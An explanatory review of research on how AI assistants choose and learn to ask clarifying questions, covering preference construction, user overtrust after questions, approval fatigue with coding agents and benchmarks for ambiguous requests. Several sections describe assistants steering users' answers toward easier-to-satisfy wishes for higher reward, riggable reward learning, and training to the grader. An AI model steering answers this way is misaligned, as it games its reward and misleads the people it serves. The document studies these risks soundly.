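Suppose a reader's weights are 2 for science, 1 for politics, 0.5 for celebrities and 0 for cooking. An option about science and cooking scores 2, and one about politics and celebrities scores 1.5. The formula gives a 62% chance that the reader picks the first option. The program would learn almost nothing from a question if every plausible set of weights predicted the same answer. The best question is one for which different plausible sets of weights confidently predict opposite answers.

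Handa and colleagues tested each method on about 40 participants, who answered questions for five minutes and then chose one article from each of 15 pairs of real *New York Times* articles. When the Bayesian program made the predictions, OPEN's choice questions led to better predictions than those written by GPT-4 alone. When GPT-4 made the predictions, its own open-ended questions worked far better than either kind of choice question. The complete OPEN system did better than GPT-4 with open-ended questions.

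These results suggest that the best form of question depends partly on what the system can do with the answer. GPT-4 made good use of free text but learned less from a series of choices, while the Bayesian program learned a lot from choices but couldn't read free text.

The wording also affected OPEN's predictions. They were significantly worse when participants saw the choice as a bare list of features that were present or absent, with a key explaining them, and one participant reported being "thoroughly confused". Participants' opinions of the questions did not reliably indicate how good the questions were. Participants felt that the choices GPT-4 wrote had covered their preferences well, but rated those choices much lower after seeing the real articles.

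### The family at breakfast

OPEN chooses questions by information gain, which doesn't measure how much an answer improves the result. M R and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for an image of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the image is for a furniture catalogue, the table probably matters more.

Suppose there are four equally likely foods and four equally likely woods, so the assistant's guess about either is right a quarter of the time. Each answer would remove two bits of uncertainty, and a system that relied on information gain would rate the questions equally. For the catalogue, let the right table be worth 10 points and the right food 1 point, with nothing for a wrong guess. Asking improves the chance of being right from 25% to 100%, so the two questions are worth:

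- the table: 10 × 0.75 = 7.5
- the food: 1 × 0.75 = 0.75

If each question takes 1 point from the user, the assistant should ask about the table and guess the food. For a pancake advertisement, the values would be reversed.

This calculation requires the assistant to know what the image is for. Suppose it doesn't, and the image has ten such details, one worth 10 points and the others 1 point each. A question about a random detail is worth about 1.4 points, so two are worth about 2.9. If the assistant instead asks "What is the picture for?", that question is worth no points by itself, but the answer lets the assistant ask about the 10-point detail next, and the two questions together are worth 7.5.

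### Training a model to ask

GATE and OPEN used GPT-4 without further training. Later researchers trained models to ask better questions by letting them practise on simulated users. M R and colleagues describe two earlier methods. One selected practice conversations by how probable they made an ideal response. The other simulated users who meant different things by the same ambiguous question, and selected the clarifying question that best recovered each user's meaning. A-MPQC, a 2026 design assistant, also switches between open, multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions depending on which ones the user answers or rejects.

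M R and colleagues made their incomplete image requests from detailed written descriptions of photographs. They had a language model split each description into separate facts, hid 1 to 15 of them, and had a model rewrite the rest as a short request. One request describes a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign on a dark pole. The hidden facts include the black horse and buggy on the sign and the blue sky behind it.

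After asking its questions, the assistant writes a description, and its reward is the share of hidden facts that appear there. During training, it has 32 conversations about each request, and whatever it did in those that scored above their average is strengthened. A fact the assistant could have guessed appears in many of the 32 descriptions, so including it earns little credit.

Training improved the assistant's questions but not its guesses. When it could ask one question per hidden fact, training raised the share of those facts it recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. When it couldn't ask anything, it recovered 14.8% before training and 13.6% afterwards.

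The assistant learned to ask questions that fall between open and yes-or-no. In an audit of the simulated user's answers, 81% of the recovered facts came from questions that named the topic but not the exact property, 18% came from questions about the specific property, and the user volunteered the other 1%. With real people, the trained assistant also asked fewer questions beginning with "is" or "are" and more questions like "What specific details should be included for the buildings".

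The rules for the simulated user probably encouraged this. It refused to answer questions that had no specific topic, so a completely open question revealed nothing. Its instructions also allowed it to give only one detail when a question asked about several, but 31% of its answers revealed two or more hidden facts. Naming a topic and leaving the rest open was therefore a good strategy.

### The test with 76 people

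M R and colleagues preregistered their test with real users, publishing their plan before they collected the data. They relaxed one rule about session length, which affected only three people. Each of the 76 participants completed three rounds with the trained model and three with the untrained one, for a total of 456 rounds. The participants' first prompts had a median length of 74 words.

The researchers measured how much closer the result came to the photograph and its full written description from the first prompt to the end of the conversation. They used cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of texts or images and equals 1 when they point in the same direction.

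| Comparison | Average gain, untrained | Average gain, trained | Advantage of training for the same photograph and number of answers (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final description with the full written description | 0.0177 | 0.0350 | 0.0337 (0.0159 to 0.0515) |
| Generated image with the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 | 0.0141 (0.0045 to 0.0237) |

The trained model roughly doubled the average gain on both measures. Its advantage is larger in the last column because people answered fewer of its questions, and that column compares conversations with equal numbers of answers. The last column measures how good the questions were, while the difference between the two averages is closer to what users got. The advantage was statistically significant on every measure after three to five answers, but on none after zero or one.

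These effects are small compared with the differences between rounds. Which model a participant used accounted for about 1% of the variation in either gain. M R and colleagues also acknowledge that higher similarity doesn't establish that users were more satisfied with their pictures. People saved time with the trained model because they answered fewer questions, and there was no detectable difference in time for the same number of answers.

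The reward also treats every hidden fact as equally valuable. A model trained this way would get the same reward for finding out about the pancakes as about the table, even if the image were for a furniture catalogue. M R and colleagues checked their simulated results with importance weights and found almost no change, but those weights measure how much a fact affects the look of the picture and don't reflect what the picture is for.

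### CLEAT: comparing asking with carrying on

*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards questions for improving the outcome of a task. In its example, an agent has to choose between two flights on the same airline with different arrival times. Asking which airline the user prefers would teach the agent something about the user but wouldn't help it choose, whereas asking when the user has to arrive would let it pick the right flight.

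During training, CLEAT pauses a simulated conversation and runs it forward several times in two ways. In some runs the agent first asks a particular question, and in the others it carries on as it would have done anyway. The user's hidden goal is the same in all of them. The value of the question is then:

average result after asking − average result after carrying on

An agent that carries on can still ask its own questions, so the difference measures only what this question adds. The question's value also depends on the agent's skill. An agent that ignores arrival times gains nothing by asking about them, but the same question may become useful once the agent has learned to compare flights. CLEAT therefore remeasures the values as the agent improves.

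The results of these runs are used to train both the agent and a small model, the controller, which learns to predict a question's value. In use, the controller scores each topic on a list and asks about the one with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero. Otherwise, the agent continues without further intervention from the controller.

With the small model Qwen3-4B, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten settings that Huang and colleagues tested. It completed 63.7% of travel tasks, compared with 50.5% for the best alternative, which had learned from demonstrations. It correctly judged whether instructions were incomplete in 84.0% of cases, compared with 77.5% for the best alternative. Some of the other leads are too small to mean much. On telecom support tasks, for example, CLEAT averaged 24.9% over three runs and the next best method 24.2%.

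Huang and colleagues also tried using information gain to choose which questions the agent practised. The agent scored lower than it did with CLEAT's measure in all six settings they compared, and lower than it did with no guidance in airline and telecom support. They suggest that informative questions may have used up turns the agent needed for the task itself.

The trained agent keeps much of what CLEAT teaches when the controller is removed, and still completed 59.5% of the travel tasks without it. However, even with the controller, the agent resolved every missing point in only 34.9% of one set of incomplete requests, although it answered 48.4% of those requests correctly.

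### IntentRL: questions before a long task

A good first question is especially valuable for agents that spend half an hour searching the web before they write a report. *IntentRL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a product manager who requests a report about deep research agents but cares only about commercial products. An agent that doesn't ask may spend that half hour on academic methods.

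Luo and colleagues create hidden wishes by removing explicit conditions from a detailed request, much as M R and colleagues do. They also pick out requirements in the rubric for grading the finished report that depend on the user's preferred focus or perspective. They arrange the resulting questions in a graph, because some make sense only after the user has answered another. The method produced 2,347 turns of practice conversation from 50 original tasks.

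The model first learns from these prepared conversations and then practises with a simulated user. Its reward depends on how closely each question matches a wish the model should be trying to uncover at that point. A message with one question earns an extra point, one with two earns half a point, and one with more earns none. Repeated or irrelevant questions lower the reward. According to Luo and colleagues, the trained agent did better than the clarification steps built into commercial research agents.

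Using the grading rubric shows the model wishes that people often leave out of a request, but it also makes the test easier to pass. An agent that has learned to ask about what graders look for should produce reports that score well with them, though the person who typed the request may care about something else.

### What these methods assume

All of these methods need a way to find the dimensions that matter. OPEN uses only its ten features, and CLEAT's controller chooses from a fixed list of topics. M R and colleagues could reward the right questions because they had the full description, which an assistant doesn't have in ordinary use. Suppose Ana's assistant can ask about the age, type and size of her photos but not about who is in them. It could ask many sensible questions and never learn that she wants to keep every picture of her late aunt. An open question such as "Is there anything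 else I should know?" would at least give her a chance to mention it.

People also have to be able to answer in the system's terms. M R and colleagues' participants had the photograph in front of them, but some still answered the untrained model with phrases such as "I think maybe gothic revival". Someone who requests an original picture has nothing to look at and may not have decided on the architecture.

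The last assumption is that simulated users resemble real ones. Li and colleagues also had GPT-4 answer questions as invented people with short biographies. The model imitated human participants well on articles and email addresses, but not on the ethics of stealing bread. A simulator may therefore be least reliable on the subjects where people's values matter most.

M R and colleagues' results also changed when real people replaced the simulated users. Training improved the gain in similarity between the descriptions by about 0.17 on average with simulated users, but by only about 0.017 with real people. This may be mainly because the simulated requests had important facts deliberately removed, while the participants wrote fairly full descriptions to begin with.

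People also stopped answering at different points than the simulated users did. M R and colleagues had trained a second version with simulated users who gave up after an unpredictable number of questions, because they thought it might learn to ask the most valuable ones first. With such users, it recovered 65.9% of the hidden facts, compared with 69.1% for the version trained with patient users. Real participants didn't seem to give up at random. The researchers suspect that participants stopped once they felt they had said enough, and propose simulated users who keep answering as long as something important remains unsaid.

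## What an answer shows, and what being asked does to the person

Suppose Ana's assistant asks whether to delete only duplicates and screenshots or everything older than a year, and she taps "everything older than a year". She may not have thought about the matter until the question appeared, though the calculations so far assume that she already had a wish, which she might misreport if she misread the question. Psychologists have found that people often work out a preference only when someone asks for it, and that how they are asked affects the preference they reach. Being asked also changes how carefully people check what the assistant does next. If an assistant is scored on how well it satisfies people's answers, it may be able to raise its score by influencing those answers.

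### Preferences that people form while answering

In the early 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets with similar average winnings. For example, a 90% chance of €10 and a 30% chance of €30 both pay €9 on average. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. If they had been recalling a fixed ranking, they would have ranked the bets the same way both times. Slovic and Lichtenstein argued that people often construct such preferences as they answer. People seem to focus on the chance of winning when they choose a bet, and on the size of the prize when they price one.

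Query theory, which Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan developed in the 2000s, is one account of how this happens. People silently ask themselves questions one at a time, such as why they should own something and why they shouldn't. The earlier question brings more reasons to mind, and those reasons can make others harder to recall.

Johnson and his colleagues used the theory to explain the endowment effect, in which people demand more money to give up an object than they would pay to get it. They asked buyers and sellers to list their thoughts in order, then scored each list. A score of 1 means every thought that raised the object's value came before every thought that lowered it, and −1 means the reverse. Sellers scored 0.62 and buyers 0.26, so sellers were more likely to start with the object's good points. When the researchers told people to begin with the question they would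 normally leave until later, the difference in price shrank or disappeared.

By the same reasoning, Ana would think first of reasons to delete if asked "Which old photos can go?" and of reasons to keep if asked "Which old photos do you want to keep?" Her answers could differ even though the photos were the same.

There is also a good case that people have stable wishes beneath their changing answers. If changing the order of thoughts can remove the difference between buyers and sellers, both groups probably had much the same reasons available. The bets were close in value, so a small influence was enough to reverse how people ranked them. Outside the laboratory, many wishes are stable, including most patients' wishes about end-of-life care. Ana is also unlikely to want to lose the picture of her passport the day before a flight, however the question is worded.

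People therefore seem to hold some wishes firmly and form others on the spot, and a single answer doesn't show which kind it expresses. An assistant could ask again in different words and see whether the answer changes, but that takes more of Ana's time. Asking again is worth the time before a permanent action, because a changed answer would be a reason to wait.

Even an answer that Ana made up on the spot is a decision as well as evidence of her wishes, like an advance directive. If she decides today that the old photos should be deleted, the assistant can move them to the recovery folder even if she had no view yesterday. But it shouldn't store her answer as a lasting preference, because the answer is weak evidence of what she will want next month.

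### The same wish, asked about in different words

Wording can change people's answers even when their wishes stay the same. This matters for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI system on people's choices between pairs of its outputs, because developers have to assume a rule for how people choose. Suppose one person buys a lottery ticket and wins, while another sensibly doesn't buy one. Someone who judges by results prefers the first case, and someone who judges by the quality of the decision prefers the second. If developers assume the wrong rule, the system will learn the wrong thing about what the person choosing values.

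In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested whether they could change the rule people use to choose between options. They taught participants a game in which a vehicle loses points for moving and gains them for collecting coins and reaching a goal. Participants then compared pairs of short paths. Because everyone had learned the same scoring, the researchers could calculate which rule best explained their choices. In one experiment, only the question differed between groups. A follow-up added tunnels that send the vehicle to a random place.

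| Version of the game | Question | People | What it was meant to favour | Effect compared with the neutral question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without chance | "Which path do you prefer?" | 9 | Nothing (neutral) | |
| Without chance | "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | 9 | Points gained along the path | Small, significant shift as intended |
| Without chance | "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | 9 | Quality of the decisions | No significant shift |
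| With random tunnels | "Which path do you prefer?" | 10 | Nothing (neutral) | |
| With random tunnels | "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | 10 | Quality of the decisions | No significant shift |
| With random tunnels | "Which path do you prefer to start with?" | 10 | Points gained plus the prospects at the end | No significant shift as intended, but a significant one towards quality of decisions |

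With nine or ten people per question, these results are only a first indication. The last row is a warning, since a carefully chosen question moved people towards a rule its designers hadn't intended. Stronger interventions had clearer effects. The two groups who saw the relevant figure beside each path (39 and 43 people) followed the corresponding rule more closely than the 42 people who saw no figure. Groups of 10 who had practised one of the rules also followed it more closely, though training in judging decisions didn't carry over to a new game.

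The study by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues shows that people can turn the same values into different answers. It doesn't show that people constructed their preferences, because the researchers had taught them what was valuable in the game. The researchers also cite evidence that people who label data often change their judgments when they believe a system will learn from their labels. Their answers then partly express what they think the system ought to learn.

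An assistant that writes its own questions can account for how their wording affects the answers, because Bayes' rule uses the probability of an answer given both the wish and the question. In the earlier example, a neutral question that Ana answers correctly 90% of the time could raise the assistant's belief in D (delete everything older than a year) from 31% to 80%.

Now suppose the assistant asks, "Shall I free up lots of space by clearing everything older than a year?" Perhaps 95% of people who hold D would say yes, but so might 40% of those who hold K (delete only the clutter), because the question mentions only the benefit. A yes then raises the assistant's belief in D to just 51%. An assistant that treated this yes like an answer to the neutral question would be far too confident. It would seldom know these percentages in practice, so it is safer to mention what the person would lose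 and gain with each option.

### What people check after a clarifying question

A good question can get an accurate answer and still have an unwanted effect on what follows. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Is That Clear?* with 180 people who used an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip. Half received an answer straight away, and the other half first answered two clarifying questions.

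Each person worked through three scenarios, each with three smaller decisions. For every decision, the scenario stated a firm requirement and left a preference open. In one scenario, the person needed a smart lock installed within a week, and the assistant could ask whether they wanted to install it themselves. The researchers had prepared all the assistant's answers in advance. Each person saw three answers, of which one was correct and the other two each broke one requirement. A faulty answer about the lock might let the person install it themselves, as they preferred, but recommend an arrangement that would take two weeks.

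The stated requirements stayed on the screen, so people could find the fault by comparing the answer with them. They then either accepted the answer unchanged or marked the parts they wanted changed and wrote a request.

| Measure | No questions | After two questions | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds | Yes |
| Time spent on the evaluation page | 81 seconds | 60 seconds | Yes |
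| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% | Yes |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% | Yes |
| Faulty answers whose fault the person named in a request | 38% | 30% | No |
| Faulty answers whose fault the person later said they had noticed | 50% | 40% | No |

People who had answered the assistant's questions accepted 60% of faulty answers when the fault lay in something the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it lay elsewhere. They named the fault in 23% of the first kind and 37% of the second. People who got no questions accepted 39% of faulty answers, so most of the extra acceptance concerned things the assistant had asked about.

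The questions also did some good. People felt the assistant understood them better, were more satisfied with it and asked for fewer changes to suit their taste. Some of the higher acceptance was therefore reasonable. Without questions, the assistant had picked an option at random wherever the scenario left a preference open, so even a correct answer might not have suited the person.

People did not clearly become worse at telling correct answers from faulty ones. The difference between the shares of correct and faulty answers they accepted was 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them. But they became more willing to accept both kinds. How much harm this does depends on how often the assistant is wrong. In the experiment, two-thirds of the answers were faulty. If only 10 of 100 were faulty and acceptance rates stayed the same, people would accept about one more faulty answer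 after questions and about 13 or 14 more correct ones.

Zheng and colleagues offer two main explanations. A completed exchange may make a matter feel settled, or people may see their own preference reflected in a paragraph and look no further. People may also read faster about a topic they have just considered. The study can't separate these explanations, because the assistant both asked the questions and used the answers. Another study could do so by tailoring answers to preferences that people had given earlier, without asking anything in the conversation.

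People's acceptance of an answer is poor evidence that it met their wishes. Suppose half of an assistant's answers are faulty. At the acceptance rates from the experiment, a person's acceptance would raise the probability that an answer is correct from 50% to 61% if the assistant had asked no questions, and to 59% if it had asked some. If any fault would lie in something the assistant had asked about, acceptance would raise the probability to only 56%. An assistant that acts first and relies on Ana to correct it should therefore expect to miss some errors, especially after it has asked her something.

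The participants faced no real consequences, and people may read more carefully when actually renting an apartment. But the faults were not unusually well hidden. In a pilot with 21 people, six found a broken requirement, while only one found a factual error that contradicted the assistant's sources. Zheng and colleagues suggest that an assistant should show which requirements it has checked and run extra checks on the parts it has asked about. In Ana's case, it could ask about screenshots and then list any documents among them before deleting the rest.

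### When people approve without reading

Coding agents ask a narrower kind of question, often dozens of times a day, when they request permission to run a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are safe, so that rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for its work. They seem much more willing to push back when a question concerns what they want done, although plans may also give them more to object to.

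Anthropic tested how closely 1,053 paid testers read permission prompts by replacing the text of one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Testers working on someone else's project may care less than developers protecting their own code. Anthropic also published these figures to support replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

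If people approve 97% of ordinary commands and 86% of dangerous ones, an approval is very weak evidence of what they wish, because it is only about 1.1 times as likely for an ordinary command as for a dangerous one. A refusal is much more informative, because it is about 4.5 times as likely for a dangerous command as for an ordinary one. This comparison is rough because the two rates come from different groups of people.

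People who review an agent's finished code show a similar trend over a longer period. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 repeat reviewers through 11,429 reviews. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. In the same projects, the approval rate for code written by people fell. The changes under review stayed about the same size, so smaller changes don't explain the trend, but better code from the agents could explain some of it.

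*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking, sometimes because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt left out information they needed. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do to the user's files.

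An assistant that learns from its user's behaviour could easily mistake this fatigue for a preference. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep working, and advises against treating it as evidence that the person wants the system to decide for them in future. If Ana quickly approves 50 deletions in a row, the assistant learns little about what she wants. It would learn more by grouping the photos and asking her once about the group that contains documents.

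Automated checks can spare people most of these prompts. A check can detect that a command would destroy files, but it can't determine whether Ana wants those files unless she has said so or her past behaviour shows it.

### When an assistant gains by steering the answer

Participants in Zheng and colleagues' study were more satisfied after clarifying questions, even though they accepted more faulty answers. If developers rewarded an assistant for satisfaction alone, training could favour questions that make people feel understood, whether or not their replies improve the assistant's work. Rewarding the assistant for fulfilling the wish a person states could similarly favour questions that lead people to state wishes that are easier to fulfil.

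Suppose Ana's assistant earns 10 points if she wants it only to remove duplicate photos, which it does well, and 1 point if she wants it to sort every photo by the people in it, which it does badly. If it asks a neutral question, she is equally likely to choose either task, so it can expect 5.5 points. If it asks "Just the duplicates, right?", she agrees 80% of the time, so it can expect 8.2 points, and the extra 2.7 come entirely from changing her answer.

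*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines this problem exactly. The agent in the paper learns its goal while already acting on it. Its learning process is a rule, P(*R* | *h*), that gives the probability of each possible goal *R* given a complete history *h* of the agent's actions and observations.

The process is riggable if the agent's behaviour can change the average goal it expects to learn. It is unriggable if, from every point in the history onwards, that average is the same whatever the agent does:

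Σ P(*h* | π) × (average goal learned from *h*) is equal for every policy π

A stricter condition is that the process be uninfluenceable. The agent's observations then only tell it which world it is in, and the world determines the goal. With μ for a possible world:

P(*R* | *h*) = Σ P(*R* | μ) × P(μ | *h*)

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be influenceable. For example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, depending on which career the first parent they ask recommends. Banking is easier and earns 10 points, while medicine earns 1.

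| What the child believes about the parents | What asking does | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, and are equally likely to favour either career | Either parent reveals the same fact | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Each parent offers an even chance of either career, but if they disagree, the choice of parent decides | Unriggable but influenceable |
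| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | The child picks the career by picking the parent | Riggable |

In the riggable case, the child would ask the mother even if asking her took away a point under both careers, because 9 points are better than 1. Asking the father would have avoided the penalty whichever career was right, so the child gives up a guaranteed point to get the preferred answer.

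A riggable agent may also avoid asking. Armstrong and colleagues simulated the choice on a small grid, with money in one direction, a stethoscope in the other and a parent on each side. Each move subtracted 0.1 points. In one version, the agent knew that both parents would say "doctor", but its learning rule gave "banker" and "doctor" equal weight until it asked. It went straight for the money and scored itself 4.9, which was half of the 10 points a banker would get, minus 0.1 for the move. Under the goal its parents would have given it, it scored −0.1, while going straight for the stethoscope would have scored 0.9.

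This example also shows why constructed preferences are awkward for a learning system. Two wordings of a question can correspond to the two parents. Asking Ana reveals a fact about her if she would give the same answer to both wordings. But if her answer would depend on the wording, an assistant that chooses the wording partly chooses the wish it will be scored on.

Armstrong and colleagues propose a remedy that works for any learning process. The agent should pursue the goal it would have learned if it had followed some fixed policy, whatever it actually does. For example, an agent told to follow the instructions that someone will put in an envelope an hour from now has a reason to write them itself. It loses that reason if it is told to follow the instructions that would have been in the envelope if nobody had switched it on. Ana's assistant could similarly aim for the answer she would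 have given to a neutral question its developers wrote beforehand.

The remedy removes the reward for steering, but the assistant still has to estimate an answer that Ana may never have given. Someone also has to choose the fixed policy. If her preference depends on the wording, using a standard question settles which answer counts but doesn't show that it is the true one. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is a serious drawback for an assistant, whose users need to be able to correct it.

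### Wishes that change because of the system

In the career example, the agent can distort what it learns about the person's goal but can't change the goal itself. Over months of use, a system may also change what the person wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that and order fast food. It isn't obvious which request the assistant should follow, and it's even less obvious if the assistant, trained to maximise her satisfaction, has spent the time between the requests soothing her worries about her health.

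To study such cases, Carroll and colleagues change the usual model of a decision problem so that the person's goal θ can change from step to step and the system's actions can affect it. In their main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him one, he rates it at −100 but becomes a believer, and he then rates each later one at +100, so the total after three rounds is +100. A system that tries to maximize the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist, against the wishes he started with.

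Making the system plan only one step ahead would prevent this but encourage other kinds of influence. Clickbait, for example, gets a good rating now and makes people distrust later recommendations. A system that looks further ahead can take that loss into account and avoid it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of planning horizon removes every incentive to influence people. They then compare eight rules for deciding whose evaluation of the system's actions should count:

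| Rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Use the person's wishes at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Use their wishes at the end | Ignores any objection they had before the system influenced them |
| Use their wishes at the start | Can lock in old wishes, or make them miserable in pursuit of an old ambition |
| Use the wishes they would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping them improve their wishes, and can still reward harmful influence |
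| Use their wishes at each moment, but only allow actions that leave the development of their wishes unchanged | Often allows only doing nothing |
| Look only one step ahead | Still allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Use one set of wishes chosen as the correct one | Someone has to decide which set is correct |
| Act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of wishes the person could come to have | Often allows only doing nothing |

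The paper compares standard RLHF for language models to the second rule, because people judge a response after they have read it. Flattery, a confident tone or a missing fact can then earn a better rating by changing the reader's judgment. The comparison depends on simplifying assumptions, and the paper's evidence is small constructed examples and proofs. Still, each of the eight rules has a counterexample, which is enough to show that it can fail. The examples also assume that the system knows every version of the person's wishes, so better learning alone would not solve the problem.

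Not all influence is bad. People use tutors and therapists partly because they want to change. The eighth rule, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, allows such influence if the person would welcome the result both before and after the change. If several actions qualify, the system must choose one for which any alternative that is better for some versions of the person is worse for another.

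For a simple chore, this rule can give a useful answer. Suppose that this evening Ana wants to delete everything older than a year, but tomorrow she may want only the clutter gone. With the payoffs used earlier, removing the duplicates is worth 4 to her this evening and 10 tomorrow, and leaving the phone full is worth 0 on both days, so the assistant can remove the duplicates. Deleting everything is worth 10 this evening but −100 tomorrow, so the rule forbids it even though she has just asked for it. Knowing both sets of wishes doesn't settle whether the assistant should overrule her, because that depends on her authority over her own photos.

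## Testing whether the system has learned the wish

If Ana's assistant deletes only duplicates and screenshots, as she wanted, it may have understood her, or it may do the same for everyone with a full phone. Suppose 90% of the people in a test want only their duplicates and screenshots deleted. An assistant that always assumes this and never asks anything will satisfy 90% of them, although it has learned nothing about any of them.

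A better test keeps the request the same and changes the wish behind it. In one run, the person who says "clear out my old photos, the phone is full" has wish K, and in another she has wish D (delete everything older than a year). An assistant that does the same thing in both runs is relying on a default. If it repeatedly does what she wants in both cases, it has probably learned something from her.

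### A test with hidden wishes

Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, turned this idea into a procedure:

1. The tester writes down the smallest set of wishes that settles what the person means. For a request about the performance of senior staff, the set might say how to measure performance and whether "senior" refers to age, rank or date of joining.
2. The system sees the request but not the wishes. It can answer or ask a question.
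3. A simulated user responds. If an answer goes against some of the wishes, the user states those wishes. If a question concerns one of the wishes, the user states that one. To any other question, the user replies that the system should use its best judgment.
4. The conversation ends when an answer fits all the wishes, or after ten turns.

The tester then counts the errors. Suppose Ana's hidden wishes are to remove only duplicates and screenshots, and to keep pictures of documents even if they are screenshots.

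| Error | Example | Where the fault may lie |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong assumption | The assistant deletes everything older than a year without asking | Its reading of the instruction, its default, or its decision not to ask |
| Repeated question | It asks about screenshots again after she has answered | Its reading or memory of her answer |
| Irrelevant question | It asks whether to sort the remaining photos by city | Its choice of question |
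| Final mismatch | It deletes her passport picture after she has said to keep documents | Its understanding of her answer, or its ability to act on it |

A wrong assumption can come from any of the three routes. If Ana had just opened the "Duplicates" album, the assistant misread the evidence it had. If it had no such evidence but most people share her wish, its default was poor. If her wish is unusual and nothing pointed to it, the assistant could only have learned it by asking.

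Dutta and colleagues count an irrelevant question as less serious early in a conversation, when the system can't yet know what matters. They divide each one by

*I*^(1 − *r*/*n*)

where *I* is the number of sensible readings of the request, *n* is the number of hidden wishes and *r* is the number the system has already learned or guessed correctly. With four readings and two wishes, an irrelevant question counts as a quarter of an error at the start, half an error once the system knows one wish, and a whole error once it knows both. These weights are a judgment about how patient users are, and other testers could reasonably choose different ones.

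### Models that assume too much or ask too much

Dutta and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on three existing collections of ambiguous requests: general-knowledge questions (AmbigQA), requests for database queries (Ambrosia) and requests for charts (nvBench 2.0). They did not tell the models that the requests were ambiguous, and the models mostly answered right away. Depending on the model and the task, only 16% to 38% of conversations were free of wrong assumptions, repeated questions and irrelevant questions.

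These rates are lower than they would be in ordinary use, because the researchers ran each request once for every reading of it. The 1,142 questions in AmbigQA became 3,649 cases. GPT-5.4 had an error-free conversation in 32% of cases, close to the roughly 31% expected from a model that always answered straight away with one valid reading. The same behaviour would succeed more often with real users, because most of them would mean the most common reading. The result shows that GPT-5.4 was hardly adapting to the person, but we can't conclude from it that the model would misunderstand two people in three.

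The researchers then gave GPT-5.4 two kinds of guidance. The first told it that requests would be ambiguous and that it should clarify everything and assume nothing. The second was a longer set of rules they had developed by having a coding assistant look for recurring mistakes in 600 conversations. The error columns in the table show averages per conversation.

| Task | Guidance | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions (weighted) | Conversations free of all three |
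|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | None | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 32% |
| General knowledge | Always ask | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 25% |
| General knowledge | Tuned rules | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 39% |
| Database queries | None | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 36% |
| Database queries | Always ask | 0.34 | 0.99 | 1.64 | 17% |
| Database queries | Tuned rules | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 45% |
| Charts | None | 1.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 20% |
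| Charts | Always ask | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 30% |
| Charts | Tuned rules | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 32% |

On the first two tasks, GPT-5.4 made far fewer wrong assumptions when it was instructed to ask, but it often asked again about points the user had already settled. For example, after a user explained that "why" referred to ability, not motive, the model might keep dividing ability into finer categories and ask about each. Asking did less harm with charts, probably because the columns of the data table limit what the model can ask about.

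The tuned rules required the model to ask all its questions at once, to treat every answer as final, and not to ask about anything with a clear conventional default. They produced the highest share of error-free conversations on all three tasks. In five repeated runs, this share had a standard deviation of about three percentage points, so the gain of almost eight points on general knowledge is unlikely to be due to chance.

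The gain is still weak evidence that GPT-5.4 can recognise an ambiguous request, because the tuned rules also included the information that every request was ambiguous. Another rule was not to settle for the most familiar reading. This suits a test in which every reading counts equally, but an assistant that followed it with real users would ask many of them about wishes it could have guessed.

The final answers were a poor measure of whether the model had learned the wish. On general knowledge, GPT-5.4 ended with the right answer in 60% to 65% of cases under all three kinds of guidance. The simulated user normally kept correcting the model until it had the intended reading. Dutta and colleagues attribute most of the remaining failures to the model's limited abilities, since a system can understand which film someone means and still not know who acted in it.

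### Programming tasks with missing details

Mismatches in the final result are easier to detect in programming, because a tester can run the finished code. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) had GPT-4o write three unclear versions of each of 750 programming problems, making 2,250 tasks. One version removed the goal ("write a function to process them"), one removed a necessary condition, and one replaced a precise term with a vague one, such as "organize" for "sort". The researchers told eleven coding agents to ask about anything unclear, and a scripted user answered when a question matched a keyword.

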